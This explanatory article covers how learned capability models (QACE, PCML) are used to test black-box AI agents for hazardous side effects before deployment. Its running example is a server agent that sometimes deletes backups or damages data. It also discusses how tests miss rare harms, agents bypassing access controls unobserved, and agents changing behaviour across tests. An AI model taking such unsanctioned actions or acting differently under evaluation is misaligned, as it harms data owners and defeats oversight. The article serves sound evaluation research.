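# Using learned capability models to find and bound the unsafe behaviour of black-box AI agents before deployment

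## What a capability model is and why it bears on safety

A capability model is a readable description of what an AI agent does when asked to achieve something. For each kind of request, it lists the conditions that affect the outcome and the possible outcomes, including side effects, with the probability of each outcome. An assessor learns the model without examining the agent's internals, by giving the agent tasks in a simulator and recording what happens. The approach grew out of AI planning, the field that studies how machines choose sequences of actions. Much of the work comes from one laboratory at Arizona State University, whose PCML algorithm dates from December 2025.

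A written capability model matters for safety because an assessor can search it. Some accidents come from two steps that are each acceptable alone but that nobody thought to test together. If the model describes both steps in the same notation, a program can look for such pairs, or longer chains, before anyone deploys the agent.

### Judging an agent from outside

The people who must decide whether to trust an agent often did not build it. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, note that the agent's internal software may be unavailable to users or hard for them to understand, and that it may change as the agent learns. Their example is a grocery-delivery robot. A customer could ask a human courier whether it would be all right to carry refrigerated goods in an ordinary bag, and a "yes" in summer would be worrying. The robot may be unable to answer in the customer's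 terms. A separate assessment program therefore gives the robot a sequence of instructions, the robot carries them out in a simulated world, and the program treats the outcome as the answer.

A black-box agent is one that the assessor can instruct and watch but not inspect. The simulator is a program that stands in for the real environment, and the assessor can reset it, return it to an earlier state and step it forward. Developers already build and test agents with simulators. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) adds that simulator access would let developers submit to outside assessment while keeping their internal software proprietary.

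Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue against relying on what agents built on large language models say they would do. A questionnaire gives the language model a short, tidy description and a few options. The same model working as an agent receives long streams of emails, files and messages, has to infer the relevant facts from them, and can act through many tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open, but the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who wants to treat the answers as a record of behaviour.

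Passive observation, too, can mislead, because agents that have learned different rules can perform equally well. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward lay at the end of one arm, and the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the reward's side. Both agents reached the reward in about 99% of runs. The researchers then set the reward's position independently of the floor. One agent still reached it 99.6% of the time. The other reached it 54% of the time when it was on the left and 47% when it was on the right, because that agent had learned to follow the floor. The researchers could tell the agents apart because they controlled the simulator.

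### States, predicates and hazards

Suppose a company wants to deploy an agent that maintains a database server. At any moment the server is in some environment state, which comprises every file on the disk, every running process and every setting. There are far too many such states to test one by one, and a person could not read even one of them in full. The assessor therefore chooses a few predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the environment. The example needs three:

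- *space-free*: the disk has room for a large operation
- *backup-exists*: a usable copy of the database is stored somewhere
- *data-intact*: the live database is undamaged

An abstraction function maps a detailed environment state to the set of predicates that are true in it. Each assignment of true or false to all the predicates is an abstract state, so three predicates give 2³ = 8 abstract states. Many detailed states map to each abstract state. For example, a server with one backup from last night and a server with four backups in different cities look the same to the assessor if the other two predicates have the same values for both.

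Published experiments simplify the agent's state just as heavily. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PCML, tested one agent on a seven-by-seven grid and recorded the agent's position only by quadrant. Predicates can also be slightly wrong. In a world of toy blocks, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava define "a is on b" as true whenever block a is higher than block b and directly in line with it, which is also true when a third block sits between them. Whoever picks the predicates decides what the model can show. If no predicate concerns the server's security logs, a capability that erases them will look harmless.

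The assessor uses predicates to define intents and hazards. An intent is a condition, written in predicates, that someone asks the agent to bring about. For clearing the disk, the intent is *space-free*. A hazard is a set of abstract states that the assessor has declared unacceptable. Here the hazard is damaged data with no backup, which covers two of the eight abstract states, one with free space and one without. Damaged data with a backup is not part of the hazard, since an administrator could restore the database from the copy. The assessor makes this judgement, and no learning algorithm supplies it.

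### Actions, capabilities and test scores

A primitive action is one of the basic moves open to an agent. In an example from Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the primitive actions are keystrokes. A user learns almost nothing about a player from a list of keystrokes, because a hopeless player and an expert have the same keys. The user wants to know the player's capabilities, for example that if the player is next to the monster and the monster is alive, the player can reach a state in which the monster is defeated. Capabilities depend on the agent's planning and learning, and a software update can change them while the keys stay the same. In user studies by Verma et al., people found descriptions of capabilities easier to understand and reason with than the primitive actions.

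The server agent's primitive actions are system commands, and any agent with command-line access can delete files. A list of permissions therefore doesn't show whether a particular agent would delete last night's backup when asked to free up space. *ACaM* (2026) also uses the term "capability model", but for a model built from the code of an agent's tools, whereas the Arizona State work learns its model from the agent's behaviour.

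A capability in the sense used from here on is what the agent does when someone gives it an intent that it can at least sometimes achieve, with its own planning and its side effects counted in. The server agent has two, with probabilities invented for illustration. "Free space", starting from a full disk, has three outcomes: in 90% of runs the agent frees the space, in 8% it frees the space and deletes the backup, and in 2% nothing changes. "Migrate the database" needs free space. It then succeeds 95% of the time and damages the data 5% of the time. (The intent of the migration would strictly need a predicate of its own. The example leaves it out because the hazard does not depend on it.)

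Researchers usually write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for actions with conditions and effects, or in its probabilistic form, PPDDL. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, give the example of a café robot that picks up an item. The robot must have an empty arm and a charged battery and must be where the item is. It then picks the item up with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1. "Free space" takes much the same shape:

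```
(:capability free-space
  :effect (when (and (not (space-free)) (backup-exists) (data-intact))
    (probabilistic
      0.90 (space-free)
      0.08 (and (space-free) (not (backup-exists)))
      0.02 (and))))        ; no change
```

The condition, on the line that begins with "when", is that the disk is full, a backup exists and the data are intact. The lines below it list the possible outcomes, whose probabilities add up to one. Any predicate that an outcome does not mention keeps its earlier value, so an empty outcome means no change. The rule covers only this starting condition, so a full disk with no backup would need a second rule, perhaps with different outcomes. A capability may have many rules.

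If the disk is full, the data is intact and there is a backup, neither capability can produce the hazard in a single run. Freeing space may remove the backup but leaves the data intact, and migration cannot start until there is space. Freeing space and then migrating can produce the hazard, so both are hazardous capabilities. This term covers any capability that can lead to a hazard, alone or in combination with others.

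Suppose a benchmark instead presents the agent with full disks and counts a success whenever the disk ends up with free space. The expected score is 98%, because runs in which the agent deleted the backup also count as successes. Averaging over starting conditions also loses information. One of the agents that Bramblett and colleagues tested, a small language model moving through the seven-by-seven grid, fetched a blue key in 80% of runs from one quadrant but failed when it started near the key, so a single percentage would describe neither situation. When told to go to the north-west quadrant, the same agent got there 10% of the time and tended to pick up a key and open a door unnecessarily.

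More refined measures go beyond raw scores without recording side effects. In the psychometric approach that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take as their starting point, a capability is a hidden quantity θ, and the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the difficulty of the task and *a* sets how sharply success falls off as difficulty rises. The formula can help to predict success on new tasks. It has no place for the deleted backup, since its only outcomes are success and failure.

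Developers of the largest models use the word "capability" in yet another way. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of industry practice, they name certain capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create biological weapons, and test whether a new model has them. Some of these tests are benchmarks, which the survey describes as quick to run but often unable to show fully what a model can do.

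Each of these claims covers more cases than were tested. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out that a benchmark score summarises behaviour on a limited set of cases, but people use it to make claims about a much larger family of tasks. They prove that for some rule-like families a system can confine all its errors to a small set of tasks that the tester never tried, so black-box testing cannot in general certify the whole family. Guarantees then require some extra structure that connects the tasks to the system. A capability model is also subject to this result. It gets its structure from its predicates, which encode the assumption that a test in one detailed state is informative about the other states that share its abstract state.

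### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model may know how to teach someone to develop a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test that offers language models dangerous tools, distinguishes what models *can* do from what they *would* do. The two are worth measuring separately, because when Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted tendencies such as risk aversion in six families of language models, measurements of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

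The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a single language model, describes capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. By these definitions, the name "capability model" is slightly misleading, because a capability model contains both. Deleting the backup while clearing the disk is a propensity, but it still appears in the capability model, at 8%, because the assessor records whatever follows the request. Bramblett and colleagues found a purer example of a propensity in a planning agent that stacks blocks. When told to place block A, the agent always put it on block C if C was clear and otherwise on block B. This preference came from how the planner broke ties between equally good options. They regard distinguishing such preferences from real constraints as an open problem.

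The mixture is mostly welcome to an assessor concerned with harm, because the damage depends on what the agent does, not on what else it could have done. But it limits what the assessor can conclude from the model. A model learned by giving the agent intents records what the agent does when asked. It may omit things the agent would do unprompted, such as tidying away old files, and it does not show how often users will make each request.

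A missing entry is not evidence of inability either. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. The server agent might be able to get around the server's access controls, but if it never did so in a test, the model will have no rule for that behaviour.

An assessor who wants to rely on a capability model must therefore answer three questions. How can they find the sequences that end in a hazard when the model contains far more capabilities than the two in the example? How can a count of test runs yield an upper limit on the probability of harm, including harm that no test run produced? And what must be true of the predicates, the simulator and the agent for that limit to hold after deployment? The limit would also have to be low enough to justify running the agent on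 a real server.

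## How a capability model is learned by setting the agent tasks

To answer any of the three questions, the assessor needs a model, which can only be learned from the agent's behaviour. The learning algorithms in this field share a basic cycle. They keep several candidate models of the agent, find a task on which two candidates predict different results, run the agent on that task in the simulator, and discard or correct any candidate that the result contradicts. A task chosen this way is called a distinguishing query.

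### Why logs are not enough

Many agents leave logs, and a model could be learned from those without a simulator, but it can be wrong. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a delivery agent that has only encountered blue crates. A program that learns from its logs may conclude that the agent can deliver only blue crates. One trial with a red crate would correct this error, but more records of blue crates would not.

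The database server's logs would have the same gap. Careful administrators back up before migrating, so the logs may hold thousands of migrations but none from the state in which damage is irreparable. A program that treats whatever was always true before an action as a requirement for it will record that migration needs a backup. The model will then omit the hazard, even though the agent would migrate without a backup.

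Such errors also occur in experiments. Verma and colleagues found that the accuracy of models learned from logs could rise and fall as more data came in, because the learner added irrelevant facts from some recordings as conditions.

A query avoids this because it is an intervention. Déletang and colleagues, for example, set the position of the maze's reward independently of the floor. Verma and Srivastava distinguish interventions on the starting state, which show what an action requires, from interventions on the choice of action, which show what the action does. They also note that an assessor cannot always change one fact alone. On the server, deleting the backup to see how the agent copes without it also frees disk space. The test therefore changes two predicates at once, unless the simulator lets the assessor set the state directly.

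Logs still have the advantage of showing how often each situation comes up in real use, whereas an algorithm that picks tests for how informative they are produces an unrepresentative sample by design.

### Agents whose actions always have the same result

The agent interrogation algorithm, which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2021, handles the simplest case, in which an action always has the same result in the same situation and the assessor knows the actions' names but not what they require or do. A predicate can appear as true, as false or not at all in an action's precondition, and likewise in its effect. Two of the nine combinations are redundant, because an action need not make true what it already requires to be true, or make false what it requires to be false. With seven combinations left, two actions and five predicates allow 7^(2×5), or about 280 million, different models. The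 algorithm starts from an empty model and fills in one slot at a time, where a slot is one predicate's place in one action's precondition or effect. For each slot it takes two of the three possibilities, uses an automatic planner to find a starting state and a plan for which they predict different results, and has the agent carry out the plan. It then records how many steps the agent completed and which predicates were true at the end. For example, a delivery agent told to load the same package onto the same truck twice completes only one step, because after the first loading the package is no longer at the depot. That rules out every model in which loading leaves the package where it was. Rejecting a partial model early saves work, because it also rules out the three models it would produce at the next slot and the nine at the slot after that.

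Often nobody can supply a list of capability names, so Verma and colleagues designed a method that discovers capabilities from recordings of low-level behaviour. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and records every state the agent passes through. In the *Zelda*-like game, these states contain pixel-level detail. The method translates each state into predicates, deletes repetitions, and treats each remaining change as a candidate capability. It then replaces particular objects with variables, so that defeating the monster from one cell and from another count as the same capability. The resulting descriptions have gaps, because a recording does not show an effect that was already true before the agent used the capability. Distinguishing queries fill these gaps. The agent works with keystrokes and game states and cannot take "defeat the monster" as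 an instruction, so the method turns each query into waypoints, a series of concrete game states, and checks whether the agent can get from each to the next. To find out whether the monster must be alive, it uses a state with the monster beside the player, followed by the same state without the monster. If the agent gets from the first to the second, the method rejects the candidate description that requires a dead monster. A failure is harder to interpret. Agents with a fixed policy failed many of these queries because the waypoints were not on the route that the policy takes.

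### QACE: adding chance

Neither of these methods can describe an agent that deletes a backup in 8% of runs. In 2023, Verma and colleagues built a method that can, called QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation). It is designed for agents whose capability names are known but whose results vary from run to run. QACE first learns what each capability requires and its possible effects, without their probabilities, and then estimates those probabilities.

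A predicate can matter in a capability's precondition or in its effect. For each predicate in each of these places, QACE writes three candidate models of the capability that are otherwise identical. In the precondition, the predicate must be true, must be false or is irrelevant. In the effect, the predicate becomes true, becomes false or stays as it was. The server agent has two capabilities and three predicates, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 such choices, and QACE makes each one by eliminating two of the three candidates.

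To learn what role *backup-exists* plays in the precondition of "migrate", QACE might first compare the candidate that requires a backup with the one that ignores it. It can set the agent a migration with free space but no backup, which only the second candidate allows. The agent migrates the database, which rules out the first candidate. A successful migration with a backup present then rules out the candidate that requires there to be no backup. The remaining candidate correctly treats the backup as irrelevant, which means the agent may put the server owner's data at risk by migrating without one.

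To find such a task automatically, QACE searches through sequences of capabilities while tracking two copies of the starting state, one for each candidate. The search ends when the copies differ, or when only one candidate allows the next capability. A plain search becomes too slow as the number of capabilities and objects grows, so QACE uses a planner designed for actions with several possible outcomes. A fixed plan would fail at the first unexpected outcome, so the planner returns a policy, which specifies what to do in each state that might come up. For the café robot, a policy might be to pick up an item if the arm is empty, carry it to the dishwasher if the arm is full, and put it down on arrival. The complete query consists of a starting state, the policy, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of repetitions.

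Sometimes the agent cannot execute the policy at all. QACE then cannot rule out either candidate, so it needs another starting state. It keeps a pool of starting states, which it collects by exploring the simulator with the capabilities whose preconditions it has already learned.

The estimation of probabilities is simple counting:

estimated probability of an effect = (times the effect followed the capability) / (times the agent executed the capability)

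If the agent has freed space 50 times and deleted the backup in 4 of those runs, the estimated probability of that side effect is 4/50 = 8%. Verma and colleagues repeated each query five times. Five runs would have only a 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%, chance of revealing a side effect that occurs 8% of the time, although runs from other queries add to the total.

Counting also requires at least one starting state from which the assessor can tell every effect of the capability apart. If "free space" starts with the backup already missing, for example, then "frees the space" and "frees the space and deletes the backup" end in the same abstract state, and the assessor cannot tell which one occurred.

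### Why PCML needed richer rules

QACE needs someone to supply the capability names. Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023), in *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, observed that earlier work had concentrated either on deterministic settings or on settings where these names are supplied. QACE also gives each capability a single precondition, which is a conjunction of predicates that must all have the right value. PCML discovers the capabilities itself, learns their probabilities, and allows many rules per capability, with conditions of any logical form.

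A single conjunction is not expressive enough to describe the agents that Bramblett and colleagues tested. The grid agent's success at fetching the key varied between quadrants, even those with the same connections to their neighbours. An accurate rule therefore needs a disjunctive condition, which lists the quadrants with "or" between them. With three predicates there are 3³ = 27 possible conjunctions, since each predicate can be required true, required false or ignored. But there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the eight abstract states into those where a rule applies and those where it doesn't, so a single conjunction can't express most of them.

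In an earlier version of PCML, Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise across objects by replacing particular objects and places with variables, as in the *Zelda* method. The same unevenness made the resulting models inaccurate, so PCML now learns a separate rule for each particular object and place.

The model needed probabilistic effects because agents of this type can fail in many ways. One such agent, a simulated robot arm that used a small language model to choose its next move, was told to put a green block on a yellow one. It succeeded in about 6% of runs. In 40% it picked up the whole tower, and in others it unstacked blocks or knocked them over. It failed partly because its object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. A model with only one outcome per situation would have to omit most of these outcomes, including the ones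 a safety assessor most wants to know about.

### From recorded runs to two models

PCML begins with a random walk in the simulator and translates the walk into abstract states. It then lists a candidate intent for each change from one abstract state to the next. For example, if some series of commands frees space on a full disk, PCML adds "make *space-free* true" to the list. PCML also transfers the change to other objects of the same type. On a server with two databases, removing the backup of one would yield a candidate intent for each. Because the candidates come from changes that have occurred, the list excludes intents that the notation allows but nothing can achieve. PCML repeats this step whenever it has new data, so the list grows during learning.

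It then gives intents to the agent, which does its own planning to pursue them. Each run adds one transition to the data: the abstract state at the start, the capability, and the abstract state at the end. The assessor can limit how many times the abstract state may change during a run. Bramblett and colleagues set no limit for the grid, the robot arm and a cooking game, and a limit of one change in their other environments.

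The choice matters for safety because the transition omits the middle of the run. An agent that damaged the data while no backup existed, and then repaired it from transaction logs, would appear to have changed nothing. A short limit would help the assessor find out whether a hazard ever occurs during a run, and so would an extra predicate that becomes true when the hazard occurs and stays true.

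For each capability, PCML then lists the distinct effects seen from each abstract state in which the agent has tried it. An effect consists of the predicates that became true and those that became false. PCML groups the abstract states that have the same list and makes each group into one rule. Suppose that all three outcomes of "free space" have occurred from a full disk with a backup, both when the data is intact and when it is damaged. Those two abstract states then share a rule. A full disk with no backup has no backup to lose, so its list is shorter and it belongs to a different group.

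PCML groups abstract states that have the same possible effects, even if those effects occur at different rates. The states in a group share one rule, which has a single list of probabilities. If the agent deleted the backup in 2% of runs with intact data and 30% of runs with damaged data, the rule would blend the two figures, because both states have the same possible effects.

PCML now writes two conditions for every rule. Let s₁, …, sₖ be the abstract states in the rule's own group, and let t₁, …, tₘ be the abstract states in all the other groups of the same capability. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the conditions are:

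pessimistic condition = s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ … ∨ sₖ

optimistic condition = ¬(t₁ ∨ t₂ ∨ … ∨ tₘ)

The pessimistic condition limits the rule to abstract states in which the agent has shown those effects. The optimistic condition extends the rule to every abstract state except those assigned to a different group based on the data. The pessimistic rules together make up the pessimistic model, and the optimistic rules make up the optimistic model.

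The pessimistic and optimistic models agree about any abstract state in which the agent has already tried the capability, because that state belongs to exactly one group. An untried state satisfies every optimistic condition and no pessimistic one. The models can therefore differ only about combinations of state and capability that the agent has never tried, so any query that separates them must reach one of those combinations.

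### Searching for the next task

Reaching an untried combination may take several steps, each with an uncertain result. PCML treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for choosing actions one after another under uncertainty. Bramblett and colleagues call it the distinguishing MDP. Its state is a pair of probability distributions over abstract states, one for each model, and both start with all their probability on the same abstract state. A move consists of choosing a capability *c*, and each model then updates its own distribution ρ to a new distribution ρ′:

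ρ′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, c) · ρ(s)

The probability of being in s′ after the move is a sum over every state s the run might have been in before it. Each term is the probability of being in s times the probability of going from s to s′. The reward for a move is the distance between the two distributions. The search calculates all of this from the learned models, and the agent does not run until the search has finished.

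An exhaustive search is out of the question. Bramblett and colleagues allowed sequences of up to 20 capabilities, and even 10 capabilities would give 10²⁰ sequences of that length. PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences gradually and spends most of its effort on promising branches. At each point in the tree it picks the capability with the highest value of

Q(s, c) + κ · √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )

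where Q(s, c) is the current estimate of the total reward from choosing *c* in state *s*, N(s) is the number of visits to *s*, and N(s, c) is the number of times the search has chosen *c* there. The second term is large for capabilities that the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle too early on the first good branch. The constant κ, set at √2 in the experiments, controls how much that counts. The search ran for 1,000 iterations per query.

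PCML has two versions, which represent the states of this search differently. The exact version, PCML-E, stores both distributions in full, with each abstract state as a string of bits. It measures the distance between the distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each state. Each node in its tree is a whole distribution, so the search evaluates a capability across all the states the run might have reached by then.

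PCML-S uses sampling to search a tree in which each node is a single abstract state. At each node, it picks a capability and draws the next state from an equal mixture of the two models' predictions. If only one model allows that state, the search earns a reward of 1, because a real run that ended there would refute the other model. If both allow it, the search continues from there. PCML-S can choose each capability based on the state it has just reached. Bramblett and colleagues credit this flexibility for its generally more accurate models, though PCML-E did better in the cooking game.

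The reward in PCML-S makes it look for new outcomes and ignore differences in how often they occur. If two models both included deletion of the backup as a possible outcome, with a probability of 2% in one and 8% in the other, the difference would not add to the reward. An assessor who needs a precise probability for a known side effect would have to run extra tests.

### One round on the server

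Suppose that, in the data PCML has collected so far, the server agent has migrated the database only when a backup existed. As before, the numbers below are invented, and a successful migration leaves all three predicates unchanged.

| Abstract state before "migrate" | Runs | Effects seen | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| free space, backup, data intact | 40 | none (38), data damaged (2) | A |
| full disk, backup, data intact | 10 | none (10) | B |
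| free space, no backup, data intact | 0 | | |

The conditions for the two rules are:

- pessimistic A: *space-free* and *backup-exists* and *data-intact*
- pessimistic B: not *space-free*, and *backup-exists* and *data-intact*
- optimistic A: anything except the state in group B
- optimistic B: anything except the state in group A

The state in the last row satisfies neither pessimistic condition, so the pessimistic model has no rule for it. This is not a prediction that migration is safe. The same state satisfies both optimistic conditions, so the optimistic model allows every effect seen so far, including damage to the data, which is the hazard here because there is no backup. "Optimistic" refers to how widely the model extends the agent's observed behaviour, and in this case only the optimistic model includes the accident.

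The search now looks for a way to reach the untried state. From a full disk with a backup and intact data, it can choose "free space" and then "migrate". The two models agree that the first step deletes the backup with probability 0.08, but they disagree about the second. PCML-E leaves a state unchanged when no rule applies to it, so the pessimistic model predicts that the server stays as it is. If the optimistic model gives the damage its observed frequency of 5%, the distance between the two models' distributions is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. That is small, but it is larger than the distance for repeating a test whose result both models already predict.

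The agent then carries out the sequence 25 times, the number of runs per query that Bramblett and colleagues used. There is an 88% chance that at least one run deletes the backup and then migrates without it, and on average two runs do. The chance that the whole query shows the hazard is only 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 10%.

Suppose one of the runs does damage the data. The state without a backup now has the same list of effects as group A, so it joins that group. The pessimistic condition for A becomes "free space, intact data and a backup, or free space, intact data and no backup", which simplifies to "free space and intact data". PCML has correctly learned that the backup does not affect whether a migration can damage the data.

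More likely, both migrations do no damage. The list for the state without a backup then contains only "no change", the same as group B's list, so the state joins that group. The new condition for B covers a full disk with a backup and a free disk without one. These states differ in two predicates, so any single conjunction that covered both would also cover other states. The optimistic condition for A now excludes the state without a backup, because it belongs to B. Both models therefore wrongly predict that migrating without a backup is harmless.

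PCML may still discover the error. It usually starts the next query from one of the states in which the last one ended, favouring those with little data. It gives each of these states a weight of n_max + 1 − n, where n is the number of transitions recorded from that state and n_max is the highest n among them. If two candidates had 60 and 2 transitions, their weights would be 1 and 59, and PCML would choose the second 98% of the time. Twenty-five migrations from the state without a backup would have a 72% chance of revealing the damage. But the search is no longer rewarded for proposing them, because the models now agree there. PCML would have to try them in a query with another purpose, or in one of the random sequences it uses when it can't find a sequence that distinguishes the models. The proof that the model is correct when the two models agree therefore assumes that every possible effect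 has already appeared in every state.

In the experiments, PCML could stop after 20 consecutive queries added nothing new, or when its time ran out. It returns the pessimistic model, which Bramblett and colleagues consider safer for unseen states. This suits someone who wants to rely only on behaviour the agent has demonstrated. Someone looking for hazards should also keep the optimistic model, because it lists the accidents the tests have not yet ruled out.

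### When observations are unreliable

The algorithms described so far assume that the recorded predicates are correct. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) point out in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* that under strict elimination a single wrong observation can remove the correct hypothesis. PCML is also vulnerable to wrong observations, since one misread predicate could add a false outcome to a rule or move an abstract state into the wrong group.

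Their algorithm, OHCAM, is meant for a robot learning what its own actions do, but it chooses tests on the same principle. It simulates several courses of action and executes the first step of the one for which its hypotheses' predictions differ most. It also learns side effects on objects not named in the action. In their example, a robot wipes a plate with a sponge, and a soda can standing on the plate falls off.

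OHCAM keeps hypotheses that have made mistakes and lowers their scores instead:

score = |C| · log α + (FP + FN) · log ε

Here |C| is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, FP is the number of changes it predicted that did not occur, and FN is the number of changes that occurred but it did not predict. Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are negative, and every extra condition or error lowers the score. OHCAM starts with very simple hypotheses, such as "this action never changes the predicate", and adds conditions only where those hypotheses fit badly.

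This tolerance would be risky in a search for rare harm, because OHCAM's hypotheses are deterministic. Suppose the server agent deletes the backup in 8 of 100 runs from the same abstract state. "Never deletes the backup" is wrong about 8 runs and "always deletes the backup" is wrong about 92, so OHCAM would choose the first and treat the deletions as noise. PCML would record deletion as an outcome with a probability of 8%. It would also record an outcome that came from a faulty reading, but the assessor can check a suspicious entry by running the test again, whereas a missing entry gives the assessor no reason to check.

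## How far the learned models can be trusted

A capability model can be wrong by including an outcome that the agent never produces, or by leaving out one that it does produce. A transition is written (s, c, s′), where s and s′ are the abstract states before and after the agent uses capability c. A model allows a transition if it gives that transition a probability above zero. In the theory behind QACE and PCML, a model is sound if the agent can produce every transition the model allows, and complete if the model allows every transition the agent can produce.

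Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A model with no rules is sound because it makes no false predictions. A model in which any capability can lead from any state to any other is complete. For the owner of the database server, an unsound model wastes time because the assessor may investigate an accident that the agent would never cause. With an incomplete model, the assessor may miss an accident that the agent could cause, because a search of the model finds only what the model allows.

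Soundness and completeness do not concern the size of the probabilities, so Verma and colleagues call a model correct only if it has both properties and also gives every effect its true probability.

### The two theorems about QACE

Verma and colleagues prove a theorem about each of QACE's two stages, learning the possible effects and estimating their probabilities. The theorem about possible effects assumes that some set of predicates, P, can express the agent's real behaviour. The learned model is sound if the assessor's predicates are a subset of P, and also complete if the assessor has all of P. An assessor who left out *backup-exists* would therefore get a model that correctly shows the agent freeing the disk but omits the deletion of the backup.

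The estimated probabilities provably converge to the true ones as the number of repetitions per query goes to infinity, if three conditions hold. The assessor must have all the predicates, the first stage must have produced a sound and complete model, and each capability must have a starting state from which the assessor can tell all its effects apart. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent samples from one distribution, so it does not cover an agent that remembers earlier tests and changes its behaviour.

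Completeness also requires every possible effect to occur in at least one run, a condition the theorem does not state. To test whether migration can damage the data, QACE has the agent migrate an intact database several times and records damage as a possible effect if it occurs in any run. The proof does not cover the case where damage is possible but occurs in none of the runs, and QACE's model would then wrongly omit damage as a possible effect. Runs from other queries reduce this risk. Verma and colleagues calculate that each capability gets at least 2 × (number of predicates) × (repetitions per query) runs. With three predicates and the five repetitions used in the experiments, that minimum is 30 runs, and an effect with a 1% probability per run has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of appearing in none of them.

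### The five theorems about PCML

Bramblett and colleagues begin with a theorem about the recorded data alone, which needs no assumption about the agent. The pessimistic model is sound and complete with respect to the recorded transitions, meaning that it allows exactly those transitions. The optimistic model is complete, so it allows all of them and possibly others. The appendix to the paper's first version, of 18 December 2025, proves the theorem in this form, but the main text calls the optimistic model sound. The appendix must be right, because in the server example the optimistic model allowed a migration without a backup to damage the data when the agent had never attempted one, so it allowed a transition that had not been recorded.

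Theorem 2 shows that learning can in principle finish. If the predicates can express the agent's true behaviour, some finite set of transitions would make the two models agree once PCML added them to its data. The set is finite because a finite number of abstract states and capabilities allows only a finite number of transitions. On the server there are at most 8 × 2 × 8 = 128. However, the theorem does not bound the number of test runs needed, and it would still hold if the agent produced one of those transitions only once in a million runs.

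Agreement between the two models is evidence that they are correct only under the conditions of Theorem 3. The predicates must be able to express the agent's behaviour, and the tests must have shown every possible effect of each capability in each state. If both conditions hold and the models allow the same transitions, those are exactly the transitions the agent can produce. Taken literally, the second condition makes the theorem trivial, because the data would already be complete. The proof uses a weaker condition, that the tests have shown every possible effect of a capability in each state where the agent has tried it. Any missing transition must then start from a state where the agent has not tried that capability, and the two models would still disagree there.

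Under Theorem 4, if the predicates can express a capability, its learned probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of samples goes to infinity. The proof applies the law of large numbers to each abstract state separately, but PCML computes one shared estimate for all the states in a group. In the earlier example, with deletion rates of 2% and 30%, the shared estimate would settle at 16% if half the tests started from each state, and more tests would not correct it. The theorem therefore seems to also require that states with the same possible effects have the same probabilities for those effects. An assessor can avoid the problem by counting outcomes separately for each state, using the data PCML already collects.

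Theorem 5 extends the conclusion of Theorem 3 to other models. If the predicates can express the agent's behaviour and the pessimistic and optimistic models agree, then every model that is complete with respect to the data should also match the agent. The theorem as stated does not require the tests to have shown every possible effect, but its proof assumes that the data contain every possible transition. Without that assumption the theorem is false, as a counterexample below shows.

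All the convergence results describe what happens as the number of tests grows without limit. They give no error bound for a finite number of tests, so an assessor who has done 25 runs, or 25,000, cannot use them to work out how wrong the model might be. Finite guarantees exist for some other testing problems. Wu and colleagues study systems tested in several environments with random outcomes and work out how many tests it takes to certify performance in all of them, which depends on how much the environments differ. Verma and colleagues cite a method by Brendan Juba and Roni Stern that learns a range for each probability instead of a single figure. That method assumes that the effects of an action occur independently of one another, which isn't true of the server agent, since it deletes the backup only in runs where it also frees space.

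### Effects that no test has shown

If an effect has probability *p*, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

PCML runs each query 25 times, so an effect with a probability of 1% has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of not appearing in any of them. The table gives the same calculation for other effects and for 500 runs.

| True probability of the effect | Chance of missing it in 25 runs | Chance of missing it in 500 runs |
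|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | almost zero |
| 5% | 28% | almost zero |
| 1% | 78% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 61% |

Suppose that "free space" has a fourth outcome, in which the agent deletes part of the live database. This happens in 1% of runs but has not yet happened in any test. If there is no backup, this single step causes the hazard. Both models use only observed effects, so neither includes the deletion. They can agree about every state and capability and both be wrong. The assessor gets no warning, because checking that the tests have shown every possible effect would require knowing about effects that nobody has seen.

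The problem grows with the size of the model. The server agent has 8 × 2 = 16 combinations of abstract state and capability. If each combination had its own harmful effect that occurred in 1% of runs, and the agent ran 25 times in each, about 12 of the 16 effects would remain undiscovered on average.

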